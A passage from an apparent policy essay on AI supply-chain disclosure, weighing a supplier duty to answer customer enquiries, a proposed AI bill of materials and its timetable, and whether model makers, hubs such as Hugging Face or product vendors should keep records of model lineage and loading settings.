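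Two existing rules have been cited as precedents for mandatory disclosure. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and the outside components in it, without prescribing a format. The US defence act for 2023 requires government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies, which they can't do honestly without knowing their own supply chains.

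Customers and regulators would make two kinds of request. They might report a danger, such as a backdoor in `tern-7b`, and expect the supplier to work out whether it is affected and what to do. Or they might ask about a particular component or source, for example, whether a model's makers collected its training data under a data protection law. The supplier could answer the second kind with a certificate or an outside assessment without revealing the details, which partly addresses the trade-secret objection.

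This approach fits the findings of ENISA's survey. Most organisations surveyed could not do much with a thousand-line inventory, but 76% rated it critical or important to hear from suppliers whether a vulnerability affects their products. The approach would also go further than the Cyber Resilience Act, which gives customers no right to that information.

The drawbacks are considerable, and Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge most of them. Customers would have to trust that the private records exist and are good enough. If the firm with 300 applications buys from 120 suppliers, it will have to send 120 enquiries about each new danger, and some will go unanswered for days. A vague duty might also give suppliers too little reason to collect anything. Outside certification could help, but the cost would be hardest on small suppliers.

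They therefore treat the duty as a step toward full disclosure. While suppliers start tracking their components, a group drawn from industry, government, research and civil society would agree on the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials. Their sample wording allows 540 days to finish that document and another 180 to write it into procurement rules, or about two years in all. They reject requiring full disclosure before the minimum elements are agreed, because suppliers would face a different form from every customer and would probably fight the requirement altogether.

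The timetable is reasonable for lineage, which nobody yet records consistently, but it seems too slow for a few facts about loading. A vendor already knows, or can find out in an afternoon, which file its product opens, which version of PyTorch it includes and whether `trust_remote_code` is on. Buyers could ask for these facts in contracts now, using names they agree on with the supplier.

### Model maker, hub or product vendor

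The maker of a model knows things that nobody else can reconstruct, including which model it started from and what it trained on, but it doesn't know how others will load the model. Tern might publish `tern-7b` in safetensors with clear instructions, and a vendor might then convert it to another format and switch off every protection. Many makers are also volunteers or based in countries where the law would be hard to enforce.

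A hub could collect some of this information with almost no extra work because it already stores the files. It could calculate a hash and detect the format for every upload, and ask uploaders to name the earlier model in a fixed field. One change at Hugging Face would cover more models than thousands of separate duties on makers. But a hub can't confirm the lineage uploaders enter, and it never receives the finished products.

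The vendor is the only one of the three that knows which file the product loads, with which libraries and settings. It has a contract with the customer, who can sue or refuse to pay if the record is false. It can also choose a different format or update the loader, which are the changes that matter most for malicious code. These are good reasons to place the main duty on the vendor, even though the maker will know more about the model's history.

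The article on Mondaq describes contract terms that could narrow that gap. The vendor would have to get the same information from its own subcontractors and model suppliers, update the record when it retrains or replaces a model, and warn the customer before a significant change reaches a production system. The customer would have the right to audit the records if they turned out to be wrong. A vendor's own word may still not be enough for a court case or forensic investigation, according to the article.

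None of this works on a volunteer who has no contract with the vendor. If the makers of an open model never recorded which model they started from, the vendor can test it against likely candidates or enter "unknown". The customer then has to decide whether a model of unknown origin is acceptable for the job. It may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for approving loans.
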